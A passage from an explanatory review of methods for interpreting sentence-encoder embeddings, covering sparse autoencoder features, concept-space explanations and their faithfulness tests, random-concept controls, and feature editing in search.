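| 64 | 85% | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 89% | 0.371 | 76% |

With more active features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the encoder more completely, but each feature becomes harder to interpret.

### Features that are not topics

Some of Shin and Kim's features, such as the one for the punk band the Ramones, could have come from a list of topics, but others could not. One responds to phrases that introduce a quotation, such as "According to Mahatma Gandhi:". Another responds to the number 21, whether it is a player's shirt number or a number of deaths, and a third to sentences with "there is". O'Neill and colleagues found a feature for papers that criticise or refute a theory. Its top abstracts make this type of claim about different subjects (string theory, star clusters and black holes).

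These examples confirm that encoders represent properties that CES misses when its list contains only Wikipedia topics. They don't show how common such features are, because the papers present selected cases.

Shin and Kim's "Ajax" feature responds to the Amsterdam football club, a British warship and a hero of the Trojan War. They label it "polysemantic", meaning that it mixes several concepts. It could equally be a feature for the name "Ajax", which would give it one consistent meaning. Other active features would then have to indicate whether the sentence is about football, ships or myths.

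An example from Park, Kim and Ko supports the second reading. The query "when does the fall start" activates a feature they describe as "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", along with features for October weather and for solstices and equinoxes. These other features make it clear that the query is about autumn, so the encoder isn't confusing the season with falling objects, although the first feature alone might suggest that it is.

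Shin and Kim's figures also suggest that some features are active far more often than others. The median feature is active on about 1 sentence in 100,000, or roughly 38 of the 3.8 million. But with 32 active features per sentence and 12,288 features in total, the mean is about 10,000 sentences per feature. The mean can be this far above the median only if a minority of features are active on a great many sentences. Most of the features active on an ordinary sentence are therefore probably these common ones, rather than the specific ones that make good examples.

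Park, Kim and Ko found that common features tend to be abstract and hard to interpret. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the feature "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had an activation of 4.94, while "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" had only 0.90. To bring out the specific features, they multiply each activation by idf(i), which is nearly the same as the factor log(n / dfᵢ) that ESA uses for words, where n is the number of passages and dfᵢ is the number on which feature i is active. After weighting, the definitions feature fell to 0.00 because it is active on almost every passage, and the 1960s feature rose to 5.80. The weighted list is much more useful for identifying the passage, but it no longer ranks features by how much they contribute to the latent vector.

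### Are the features separate concepts?

Shin and Kim argue that their features are independent rather than redundant because their directions are nearly perpendicular. In the SAE with 12,288 features, the absolute value of the cosine between two features averages 0.041 across all pairs.

Random directions would do even better on this measure, although they stand for no concepts. In d dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.025 for the 1,024 dimensions of e5-large-v2, so the learned features are more alike than random directions. The learned features' average also rose with the size of the SAE, from 0.037 with 4,096 features to 0.041.

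The average would not reveal duplicates either. If every feature had ten exact copies among the other 12,287, the copies would raise the average by less than 0.001. Each feature's highest cosine with any other feature would be more informative, since it would be close to 1 for a duplicate.

Good features also probably don't need to be perpendicular. "Football" and "rugby" are separate concepts, but an encoder that places similar texts together should give them similar directions. Evidence that two features represent separate concepts has to come from the texts that activate them, as in the intruder test.

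### Using the features to identify and rank texts

Park, Kim and Ko also tested whether people can use the descriptions to identify a passage. They showed six graduate students in machine learning the names and weighted activations of a passage's features and asked them to pick the passage out of ten. The students were right for 94% of 600 passages. The nine wrong options were random passages, so knowing the general subject would often have been enough.

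In a harder task, the students saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. Their accuracy was 90% to 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. Park, Kim and Ko don't report how well people do without the features, so most of these figures are hard to interpret.

One set of pairs in the task partly makes up for the missing comparison. In these pairs, SimLM had ranked the correct passage outside the top thousand results and a passage not marked as correct inside them. Someone who chose the better answer to the query would usually have been wrong, yet the students predicted SimLM's ranking 92% of the time, so the features must have helped them. But the students may have compared which features the query shared with each passage and how strong the activations were, which would work even if the feature names were inaccurate.

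The features can also explain individual retrieval failures. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about the immune system near the top and missed the correct passage, which is about viruses. The query and the wrong passage share a feature for the immune system. The correct passage has a feature for viruses as not-quite-living things that need a host, but this feature is not among the query's strongest.

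Another way to test how much the features preserve is to search with them alone. Park, Kim and Ko treat each active feature as if it were a word in the passage and rank passages with a variant of BM25:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ g(qᵢ) g′(dᵢ) idf(i)

The sum runs over the features active in both the query q and the passage d. The functions g and g′ reduce large activations so that no single feature dominates, and g′ also corrects for passages with a high total activation. For example, g(z) = 3.5z / (z + 2.5) gives 1 for an activation of 1 but only 2.3 for an activation of 5.

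| Method | Search score on MS MARCO | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.183 | 0.67 GB |
| SAE features, 32 active | 0.343 | 0.57 GB |
| SAE features, 128 active | 0.368 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM's original vectors | 0.411 | 26 GB |

With 128 active features, this search keeps about 90% of SimLM's score. It also finds passages that share no important words with the query, such as a passage containing "uterus" when the query has "womb". The question-based embeddings scored below BM25 on their search tests, so the SAE features seem to retain much more of what search requires, although the encoders and test collections differ. Much of the success depends on the weighting, without which the score with 32 active features falls from 0.343 to 0.274. *Latent Terms* describes the vocabularies inside search encoders more generally as easy to extract and ready for BM25.

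### From words to the sentence vector

An SAE trained on sentence vectors doesn't show which words in the text activated a feature. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, start from the token vectors instead. They learn a dictionary of directions, called atoms, and write each token vector as a weighted sum of a few atoms. If the encoder averages its token vectors, the sentence vector s is the same kind of sum:

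s = Σₖ z̄ₖ dₖ

Here dₖ is atom k, and z̄ₖ is its average activation over the tokens. The contribution of atom k to the sentence is

aₖ = z̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sentence has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6). Averaging the activations gives s = (0.6, 0.3), and the contributions are 0.36 and 0.09. These add up to 0.45, the squared length of s, so the first atom accounts for 80% of the sentence vector and the second for 20%. Contributions can also be negative when one atom partly cancels the others.

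The sentence embedding is just an average of token representations, so we can in principle trace each contribution to it back to particular words. But an atom that is weakly active on every token can have the same average as one that is strongly active on a single token.

Tehenan and colleagues tried this on 20,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, and focused on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder with 384 dimensions. Their main dictionary has only 64 atoms. One is active mostly on adjectives before nouns, such as "technical" and "major", another on surnames, and another on numerals.

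The training loss also rewarded the dictionary for predicting each word's part of speech and grammatical role, so grammatical atoms were to be expected. The method therefore partly specifies concepts in advance, as S³BERT does. Without such guidance, an SAE may not find the concepts a researcher has in mind. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests SAEs on sentence vectors whose concepts were known beforehand, such as "actor" as the subject of the sentence. Top-k SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained with labels for them.

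Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence vectors, and punctuation contributed little. This fits the idea that the vectors mainly represent content, but the totals aren't adjusted for how often each type of word occurs. Nouns are common, so they would make up a large share of the total even if each one contributed no more than any other word.

### Families and splitting

SAE features overlap in the texts on which they are active. O'Neill and colleagues use this overlap to group them into families, each with one general feature and several specific ones. They first keep only features whose names scored well. For every pair of features, they count the abstracts on which both are active, and divide by the number on which the first is active:

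C(i, j) = (abstracts with both i and j) / (abstracts with i)

Suppose a feature for galaxies is active on 100 abstracts, a feature for dwarf galaxies is active on 10, and both are active together on 9. C is 0.9 starting from dwarf galaxies (9 of 10) and 0.09 starting from galaxies (9 of 100). O'Neill and colleagues discard values below 0.1, connect the remaining features into a tree along the strongest links, and point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. Here, "galaxies" becomes the parent of "dwarf galaxies".

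Typical families had five to seven features. In the astrophysics SAEs, a child was active together with its parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with another child, compared with only 1.2 to 3.5 times as often in the machine-learning SAEs. Part of the gap between parents and other children arises because the parent is active on more abstracts and so coincides more often with every feature. Only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family whose shared description met the standard applied to the names of individual features. The families are therefore useful for browsing some of the features, but they are not evidence that the encoder arranges all its concepts in a hierarchy.

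Unlike feature families, which exist within one SAE, feature splitting appears when SAEs of different sizes are compared. Several narrow features in the larger SAE cover what a single feature covers in the smaller one. O'Neill and colleagues found a feature for periodicity in all three of their main astrophysics SAEs, and the largest also had a feature for nearly periodic variations in blazars, a type of bright galactic centre. The loss encourages such additions, as the toy example with Spanish football showed.

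Many features don't split. When 16 features could be active at once, more than 1,100 recurred almost unchanged in SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The number dropped sharply when more features could be active.

Features don't split into a neat tree. If they did, matching the largest SAE's features directly to the smallest's would give the same results as matching them through the middle one. Except for the features that recur, the two methods often disagreed. Some matches also made little sense. For the feature on Luminous Blue Variables, a class of stars, the matches in the largest SAE included features on Lyman Break Galaxies and Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the encoder places these near one another because their abbreviations, LBV, LBG and LTB, look alike.

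### How the list depends on size and training texts

Because of feature splitting, an encoder has no single list of concepts for an SAE to discover. Given the same latent vector, a small SAE might label a text "periodicity" and a large one "oscillations in blazars". A concept may be missing only because the SAE had no spare feature for it.

A larger SAE isn't always better. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features of image embeddings to human-annotated concepts. They then changed one attribute of an image at a time and checked whether the matching features responded as expected. The responses could match expectations less well when the SAE was larger.

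The concepts that appear also depend on the training texts. O'Neill and colleagues used the same encoder for an astrophysics SAE and a machine learning SAE, but most features of one had no close counterpart in the other. Astrophysics features about machine learning had an average cosine of only 0.59 with their nearest matches in the machine learning SAE. Giving these features the names of their matches lowered the correlation by only 0.07 on average, so some concepts were similar even though their directions differed.

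The reverse also occurred in ten pairs of features, which had almost the same direction (cosine above 0.95) but unrelated names. In one pair, the astrophysics feature was named "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and the machine learning feature was named "Subgraphs and their representations". Both names fit the abstracts they came from, but neither describes what the direction means across all texts. A feature's name therefore summarizes how it behaves on one collection, and a user who applies the SAE to other texts should test the names again.

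Reconstruction transfers to new texts better than the feature names do. Park, Kim and Ko applied their MS MARCO features to two medical collections. With 32 active features, the rebuilt vectors kept 83% and 89% of SimLM's search score, compared with 80% on MS MARCO. The SAE can thus represent medical texts about as well as ordinary ones, even though its feature names came from other passages.

Two SAEs of the same size trained on the same texts may also learn different features, because training starts from random values. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes in its full title that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. If two encoders have different feature lists, the differences can therefore come from the SAEs rather than the encoders. Comparing encoders requires controlling for this, for example by training one SAE on both.

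## Do the concepts reported match what the encoder represents?

Someone could name SRoBERTa's dimensions after random words, and the output would be readable and agree perfectly with the encoder, but it would explain nothing. Simhi and Markovitch raised this objection against DMA, but it applies equally to tests of CES. A test supports the concept names only if wrong names would have given a worse result.

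### Readable and faithful explanations

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) scores readability and faithfulness separately. It estimates a concept's readability from the coherence of the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, also separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems reasonable to people. For example, naming dimensions with random words would make them readable without making the names faithful.

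Faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can directly observe the reasoning an explanation is supposed to reflect, so researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. An explanation method can therefore look faithful on one task or model and unfaithful on another. The thesis treats validation as an open problem.

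*NeuroFaith* (2025) distinguishes two versions of faithfulness for language models that explain their own answers. The first is the share of the concepts in an explanation that researchers can decode from the model's internal states, and the second is the share that influence the answer. If an explanation mentions four concepts, of which three can be decoded and one influences the answer, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25.

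The same distinction applies to sentence encoders, where a concept can be present in the vector but barely affect the similarity scores. The published tests of CES mostly measure whether the concepts are present.

### Agreement between classifiers

The classifier comparison that Simhi and Markovitch used to check the wording of concepts also tests CES itself. It measures how often a classifier trained on latent vectors and one trained on conceptual vectors choose the same class, across seven collections of texts sorted by topic.

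With random forests, which combine many decision trees, agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across collections. With nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign a text to the class of the most similar training texts, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups, accuracy fell by 11.6 points when conceptual vectors replaced latent ones. The conversion therefore lost some useful information or made it harder for the classifier to use.

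The highest agreement scores are weaker evidence than they look. If two classifiers each classify 95% of texts correctly, they must agree on at least 90% (0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90), even if they rely on entirely different information. When the classes are easy to tell apart, a classifier that used ESA's word-count scores, which don't depend on the encoder, could therefore also reach high agreement.

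The lowest scores may also be misleading. Training a random forest involves random choices, so two forests trained on the same latent vectors would disagree on some texts too. Their level of agreement would be a fairer standard for CES than 1.

The difference between the two types of classifier fits the earlier argument about rotation. A decision tree usually splits texts on one coordinate at a time, so changing the axes can change its answers. A nearest-neighbour classifier depends only on which texts are close together, so rotation does not affect it. Its higher agreement is to be expected if CES roughly preserves the distances between texts, whatever the concepts are called.

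Simhi and Markovitch also tested CES on 1,000 triplets of Wikipedia texts, where the task is to decide which of two texts is closer to a third. CES made the same choice as SRoBERTa in 82% of cases, and SRoBERTa chose correctly in 73%.

These two figures show that CES reproduced some of the encoder's mistakes. CES agreed with SRoBERTa in 82% of cases, but both can have been right in at most 73%, so they made the same wrong choice in at least 9%. SRoBERTa was wrong in 27% of cases, so CES repeated at least a third of its errors. But any method may get some triplets wrong, for example because the text marked as closer has less in common with the third text. Running ESA on the same triplets would show how many of the shared errors are specific to SRoBERTa.

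Neither experiment tests the concept names directly, because neither the classifiers nor the triplet comparisons use them. If someone computed all 768 concept scores correctly and then shuffled the names, so that the score for "Viruses" appeared under "Team sports", every result above would stay the same. The names affect the results only because the encoder turned them into the directions used to compute the scores, and other directions might have worked just as well.

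### Meaningless concepts can work too

A small example shows how meaningless concepts can preserve everything a classifier needs. The text about a Spanish football club has the latent vector (0.6, 0.8), as before, and a travel guide to Spain has (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.6. The concepts are two nonsense phrases, "bird pizza", with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and "copper Tuesday", with (−0.6, 0.8).

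| Text | Bird pizza | Copper Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Football club | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Travel guide | 0.80 | −0.60 |

The cosine between the two rows is 0.96 × 0.80 − 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.6, the same as before. A nearest-neighbour classifier would agree with the encoder on every text, although the explanation of the football text would be "bird pizza".

These two phrases preserve the cosine exactly because their vectors are perpendicular. Random directions usually aren't, but a large number of them still preserves distances approximately. According to one version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitable set of K random directions keeps the squared distances among N points within a fraction ε of their original values if

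K ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 1,000 texts and ε = 0.3, the formula gives K = 768, which happens to be the usual size of C*. The error bound ε is guaranteed even for the worst pair. For a typical pair, the error with 768 random directions is only about 5%.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that even fewer directions may be enough. They study image classifiers that convert a network's internal vector into concept scores and then predict a class from those scores. Suppose the vectors vary only within m dimensions of a larger space, so that each can be written as a = Uz, where U holds m perpendicular directions. If P is a matrix of at least m random concept directions and c = Pa are the scores, then

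a = U(PU)⁺c

The classifier can therefore recover the original vector from the random scores without using the concepts' intended meanings. If a collection's vectors varied in only 100 of 768 dimensions, 100 random concepts would be enough to recover them. Schmalwasser and colleagues confirmed in experiments that random concepts can achieve competitive accuracy.

The problem is even simpler when both steps are linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that a classifier with weights W_f on concept scores W_c f(x) computes W_f W_c f(x). Because W_f W_c is a single matrix, this is an ordinary linear classifier on the original vector f(x). On ImageNet100, a collection of images in 100 classes, such a model was more than 85% accurate with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, and about as accurate with terms from Roman law.

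Tapli and colleagues addressed this by adding a non-linear layer, after which accuracy depended more on the choice of concepts. This may not fully solve the problem, because Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof also covers some non-linear functions, provided the classifier is flexible enough to reverse them.

Simhi and Markovitch used random forests and nearest neighbours, so the linear argument doesn't explain their results, but the preservation of distances might. Random texts also differ from random directions, since an encoder may place all texts in a limited part of its space. The LDIR results suggest that this difference matters little when many texts are used, because similarities to a few hundred unnamed sample texts preserved most of the encoder's performance.

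### Controls for concept names

One can measure how much the names contribute by repeating a CES experiment with other texts in place of the concepts. If real concepts gave an agreement of 0.90 and random phrases gave 0.89, nearly all of the agreement would come from preserved geometry. Simhi and Markovitch's baseline, DMA, does not isolate the effect of the names, because it changes how scores are computed as well as which names appear.

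*Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds a random baseline by joining one to five random words. A control for CES should also match the length of the category names, since phrase length may affect where an encoder places a phrase. It should use lists of several sizes, because 768 random phrases may preserve almost everything, while a list of 37 leaves more room for good concepts to outperform random ones.

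Different controls test different things:

| Control | What changes | What a worse result would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | The encoder embeds nonsense instead of category names | Meaningful phrases give more useful directions |
| Irrelevant concepts | The list covers an unrelated subject, such as Roman law | The choice of subject matters |
| Shuffled names | All scores stay the same but appear under other names | People or models that read the names rely on them |

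Classifier agreement cannot change when the names are shuffled, so that control is useful only in tests where someone reads the names.

Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant and irrelevant concepts should become standard practice. They also propose a measure that doesn't require training a classifier. It standardises the concept scores for each image, converts them into probabilities pₖ with the softmax function and computes the entropy:

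H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. With four concepts, the standardised scores (3, 0, 0, 0) give an entropy of 0.76 bits, and four equal scores give 2 bits. Entropy could help users of CES notice when no concept on the list fits their texts, but it measures only how selective the scores are, so it is also low when one wrong concept has a very high score.

A control with random concept names can reveal problems with how researchers assign concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in an existing image classifier, VLG-CBM, with phrases such as "bird pizza". The classifier could still identify some images correctly from only one or two of them. VLG-CBM assigns concepts according to an image's class, so a concept detector can learn to recognise the class itself, whatever the concept is called.

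*MAxBench* (2026) tests methods that look for a small set of directions in which a language model represents a concept. It uses random nouns as a control, since there is no reason to expect them to share such a set. In the language model Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts scored below the random nouns. Either the model represents these concepts in a form the benchmark doesn't cover, or the methods failed to find them. Without the control, readers might have mistaken these concepts' scores for weak evidence of structure.

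### What people can infer from three concepts

Simhi and Markovitch also ran an experiment that depends directly on the names. Three people saw only the top three concepts for a text and guessed its class. Their guesses matched a random forest's in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the collection.

The choice of texts makes this result more informative. For each collection, Simhi and Markovitch sampled ten texts that the random forest had classified correctly and ten that it had misclassified, except for Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, which had only seven misclassified texts. Someone who always answered with the true class would agree with the random forest only on the ten texts it classified correctly, which is 50% of the sample, or 59% for Ohsumed.

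A rater who matched 17 of the random forest's 20 answers must have matched at least seven of its ten wrong ones, and a rater who matched 13 must have matched at least three. When there are more than two classes, matching a wrong answer also means choosing the same wrong class. The concepts therefore seem to have conveyed something about why the random forest made its mistakes.

However, the samples are small. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for collections of 20 texts, calculated as if each text were an independent trial.

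| Matches | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |

The interval for 17 matches excludes 50%, but the interval for 13 includes it, so 13 matches alone could have come from a rater who knows the true classes but learns nothing about the classifier. The two intervals overlap widely, so there is little reason to conclude that CES explains one collection better than another.

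It is also unclear how the three concepts relate to what CES would normally show. Simhi and Markovitch applied feature selection before the ratings to narrow the list of concepts, but do not state whether this step used the class labels. If it did, the raters saw concepts chosen partly because they separate the classes. For news articles, this might keep "Sports" and discard "Mass media", even when "Mass media" has the higher score. The raters' task would then be easier, although the selection would not reveal the classifier's answer for any particular text, because it is the same for all texts. The result would also be weaker evidence about the unfiltered lists that CES produces. The refined list C* can also draw on class labels.

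People and classifiers can also make the same mistake because the text is misleading. An article about a government suing a technology company might be labeled "world", while its content suggests "business". If a classifier chose "business", raters who saw the top three ESA concepts might too, even though ESA doesn't use the encoder. Showing ESA concepts to one group of raters and CES concepts to another would show how much of the agreement comes from the text and how much from the encoder.

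### Encoders as raters

To compare CES with DMA, Simhi and Markovitch replaced the human raters with language models. These models generally matched the classifier more often when given concepts from CES than from DMA. The two exceptions were both on AG News, a collection of news articles in four broad classes. This may be because the classes are so broad that a single word, such as "stadium", can be enough to recognise a sports article.

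One of the raters was SRoBERTa, the encoder that CES was explaining, so its ratings are less independent than a person's. CES selects concepts that SRoBERTa places close to the text. If SRoBERTa then picks the class whose name is closest to those concepts, it uses the same similarities again. For example, if a text is 30 degrees from a concept and the concept is 20 degrees from a class name, the text can be at most 50 degrees from the class name. SRoBERTa will therefore tend to pick a class whose name it already places close to the text, whether or not the concept makes sense to people.

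The earlier sentence about a contagious virus shows how this could hide an error. "Viral marketing" was among its top concepts on C³. A person seeing only that name would probably assign the sentence to business. SRoBERTa might still assign it to health, because it places "viral" near "virus", and the mistaken concept would count as a successful explanation. DMA benefits less from this, since the words it reports may be far from the text.

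*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a similar weakness in tests where a language model predicts a neuron's activations from a written description. A high score may reflect a good description or only the predictor's skill at recognising patterns. O'Neill and colleagues' tests of SAE feature names have this weakness too. Such tests can still expose poor descriptions. In a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL that Feldhus and Kopf discuss, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

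A better argument for CES over DMA does not depend on raters. *Towards Transparent AI* describes a consistency test that checks whether an explanation stays the same when the model's configuration changes but its decisions do not. Rotating all of an encoder's outputs is such a change. The earlier example with SPAIN, SPORT and TEAMS showed that rotation can change DMA's description of a text but not the CES scores, so at least one of DMA's two descriptions must be a poor account of the encoder's behaviour.

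Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a rotation would also leave the scores for "bird pizza" unchanged. No other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a direct critique of CES, so almost all the evidence on its faithfulness comes from its developers.

### Checking one concept at a time

A concept space can preserve the distances between texts even if some of its concepts are misplaced. Finding them requires testing each concept on texts whose subject is already known. Feldhus and Kopf describe several such tests for model components. A good description should cover all the inputs that activate the component and no others.

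One could test CES by collecting texts about viruses and texts about other subjects, then checking whether "Viruses" scores higher on the virus texts. Suppose two virus texts score 0.50 and 0.42, and three other texts score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one virus text and one other text, in which the virus text scores higher. Here that is five of six pairs, or about 0.83. A concept that separates the groups perfectly gets 1, and a random phrase should average about 0.5 over many concepts.

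If the comparison texts are about football and tax law, "Biology" might do as well as "Viruses". Texts about bacteria would be a harder test and would show whether the encoder places the name at the right level of detail. This test would also help explain results such as "Viral marketing". If that concept scored highly on many virus texts and poorly on texts about advertising campaigns, the error would come from where the encoder places the name.

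Longer concept names pose a particular problem. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) argues that encoders can represent concepts faithfully only if they combine the meanings of words correctly. It distinguishes five types of modifier by how they change a noun's meaning (intersective, subsective, relational, modal and privative). A red car is both red and a car, but a fake passport isn't a real passport, and an alleged crime may not be a crime. An encoder has to represent all these combinations in one space and compare them with a single similarity function.

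The paper tests this by searching for concepts. An encoder should place a description near any phrase that means the same thing, even if the wording is very different. CES depends on this ability because many Wikipedia categories are compounds, such as "Hypothetical life forms" or "Organizations associated with the COVID-19 pandemic". If an encoder treats "Hypothetical life forms" as roughly "life forms", a high score doesn't show that the text is about anything hypothetical. Users can check for this by scoring the same texts on two equivalent names for a category and on its noun alone.

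Methods that learn concepts from examples have other sources of error. Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two in image models:

- The training examples may differ from the inputs to be explained. A detector for "stripes" trained on fabrics may fail on animals, even though the meaning of "stripes" is the same. As a warning sign, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the error may be.
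- The training labels may contain systematic errors. Random errors can cancel out, but a labelling model that always reports "sky" and "clouds" together teaches the detectors to confuse them.

Both problems can affect the question-based methods for text. Suppose a language model answers a question wrongly for a random 10% of texts. The average label is then 0.9 where the true answer is yes and 0.1 where it is no, so a well-trained classifier with a threshold of 0.5 can still answer correctly. But if the language model consistently mistakes chemistry for math research, much as Benara and colleagues observed, the classifier will learn to do the same. Sun and colleagues' classifiers agree closely with GPT-4o-mini, but this doesn't rule out such mistakes, because both would make them.

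CES avoids errors in training labels because it uses none, but the difference in length between category names and articles may distort its scores. Testing each concept on labelled texts of the intended length would detect this.

### Concepts that are present but have little effect

Even a concept that passes all of these tests may have little influence on the encoder's similarity scores. Researchers can test for influence on a model's output by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as expected from the concept's description. Feldhus and Kopf consider such tests the most rigorous because they go beyond correlation.

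*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. It moves a network's internal vector in the direction of a textual explanation and measures the classifier's confidence in the class the text is supposed to explain. With some existing methods, confidence fell, so the description counted against the classifier's decision even though it seemed to match the image.

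Sentence encoders have no class scores, so a test for them needs a different output. Using the CES score of the concept itself would be circular, because adding a multiple of the embedding for "Viruses" to a text's latent vector automatically raises its cosine with "Viruses". The same is true for "bird pizza". A meaningful test has to use other texts, for instance by checking whether the changed vector moves closer to articles about viruses than to articles on related subjects.

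## What happens when a concept is removed from an embedding?

A feature's name describes the texts that activate it, while changing the feature tests whether it affects what the encoder does. If a feature stands for jumping, removing it from a search query should bring up fewer texts about jumping and leave the other results mostly unchanged. This prediction depends on the feature's name, so a wrong name can make it fail, which could not happen in the classifier tests of CES.

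With an SAE, the test has four steps:

1. Encode the query as a latent vector x, and use the SAE to convert x into feature activations z.
2. Set the activation zᵢ of the chosen feature to 0, or raise it to strengthen the concept.
3. Decode the changed activations into a new latent vector.
4. Rank the texts again by their cosine with the new vector.

In the earlier example, the text about a Spanish football club has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), with activations of 0.6 for Spain and 0.8 for sport. Used as a query, it has a cosine of 0.8 with a match report at (0, 1) and 0.6 with a travel guide at (1, 0). Setting the sport activation to 0 changes the query to (0.6, 0). Its cosine with the match report falls to 0 and its cosine with the travel guide rises to 1, so the travel guide now ranks first.

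The edit works perfectly here because the two features are perpendicular. Suppose instead that a query combines "football" at (0, 1) and "rugby" at (0.6, 0.8), each with an activation of 0.5. This gives (0.3, 0.9), whose cosine with the football direction is about 0.95. Removing the football feature leaves (0.3, 0.4), which still has a cosine of 0.8 with that direction. Setting a feature to 0 removes only its own contribution, so similar features can still contribute to the same direction.

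### Search results before and after an edit

Shin and Kim tested concept removal on e5-large-v2 with the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators" by setting a feature labelled "Industrial Safety" to 0. The former top result, about safety during maintenance and repair, fell to ninth place. Sentences about regulations rose, including one about a new rule on rest breaks for drivers and one about a change in the policy on filming permits. The shift fits the label, but rest breaks for drivers are also a safety measure, so some of the concept may have remained.

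For three more queries, Shin and Kim print excerpts from the top five results.

| Feature set to 0 | Subject of the query | Top five before | Top five after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping Activities | a jump record at the Olympic trials | five on jumping | one on jumping |
| Bridge Infrastructure | a delay in building a bridge | two mention a bridge | none mentions a bridge |
| Climate Change Awareness | a policy shift on carbon tax credits | four on carbon or climate | none on carbon or climate, one on an environmental tax |

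The remaining jumping sentence, about long jump world record holder Mike Powell, ranks fourth both before and after the edit. Its cosine similarity with the query rises from 0.8445 to 0.8495, although removing jumping should have lowered it. In all three cases, the score at every rank from first to fifth is higher after the edit.

The SAE may have caused this rise. Its reconstructions are not exact, so decoding loses some of each vector even when no feature is changed. If the lost part is mostly detail specific to the query, the decoded query will be closer to an average text and have higher cosine similarities with many sentences. Some of the ranking changes could then come from decoding rather than from removing the feature.

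Passing the query through the SAE without changing any feature, then searching with the result, would separate the two effects. Shin and Kim don't report this baseline, but *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) does for BGE, another search encoder, with both queries and passages rebuilt. On MS MARCO, the average of 1 divided by the right passage's rank fell from 0.361 to 0.298 with 32 active features, and to 0.346 with 128. On a set of other search collections, it fell from 0.370 to 0.255 with 32 active features. Scores fell even though Kang and colleagues had added a training loss term to preserve the similarities between queries and passages. Shin and Kim did not use such a term.

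One can also avoid the problem by editing the original vector directly. The decoder is linear, so changing an activation from zᵢ to v shifts its output by (v − zᵢ)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Adding this shift to the original vector gives

x′ = x + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

Adding the feature's direction to the embedding x keeps whatever the SAE does not reconstruct. O'Neill and colleagues describe this as equivalent to editing the activations and decoding, but this is true only when the SAE reconstructs x perfectly.

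Shin and Kim's cases also include no comparison with removing other features. Removing a different feature of similar strength might have displaced the jumping sentences too, since the top five scores before the edit differ by less than 0.005. Four queries are too few to show how often such edits work.

### Edits on many queries

O'Neill and colleagues tested edits on 50 literature searches in astrophysics and 50 in machine learning. For each query, they set one randomly chosen active feature to 0 and raised another that was inactive and perpendicular to it. A language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the edit and tried to pick the changed feature from five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

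As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query's text to play down the first concept and emphasise the second. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two methods at equal fidelity, measured as the cosine between the original and changed query vectors. At a cosine of 0.75, the SAE edits were about 20% more accurate than rewriting. These edits are substantial, since that cosine corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. Adding a perpendicular vector 88% as long as the query would have the same effect on the cosine.

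This test depends on the feature names, because the language model chose between them. Shuffling the names would have reduced the model's accuracy to about chance. However, O'Neill and colleagues used only features whose names had scored above 0.9 in an earlier naming test, so the result doesn't apply to typical features.

Raising a feature is also a weaker test than removing one. Each feature's name came from the abstracts that activated it most, and raising the feature moves the query towards those same abstracts, so success may only confirm that the name fits the texts it came from. The raised activations went as high as 5, while active features in the three main SAEs averaged only 0.05 to 0.13. A feature raised to 5 would overwhelm the original query.

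O'Neill and colleagues also adjusted whole feature families at once. This was about as accurate as editing single features, but it beat rewriting only when it weakened a concept. This fits the football and rugby example, in which removing one feature left a similar one in place.

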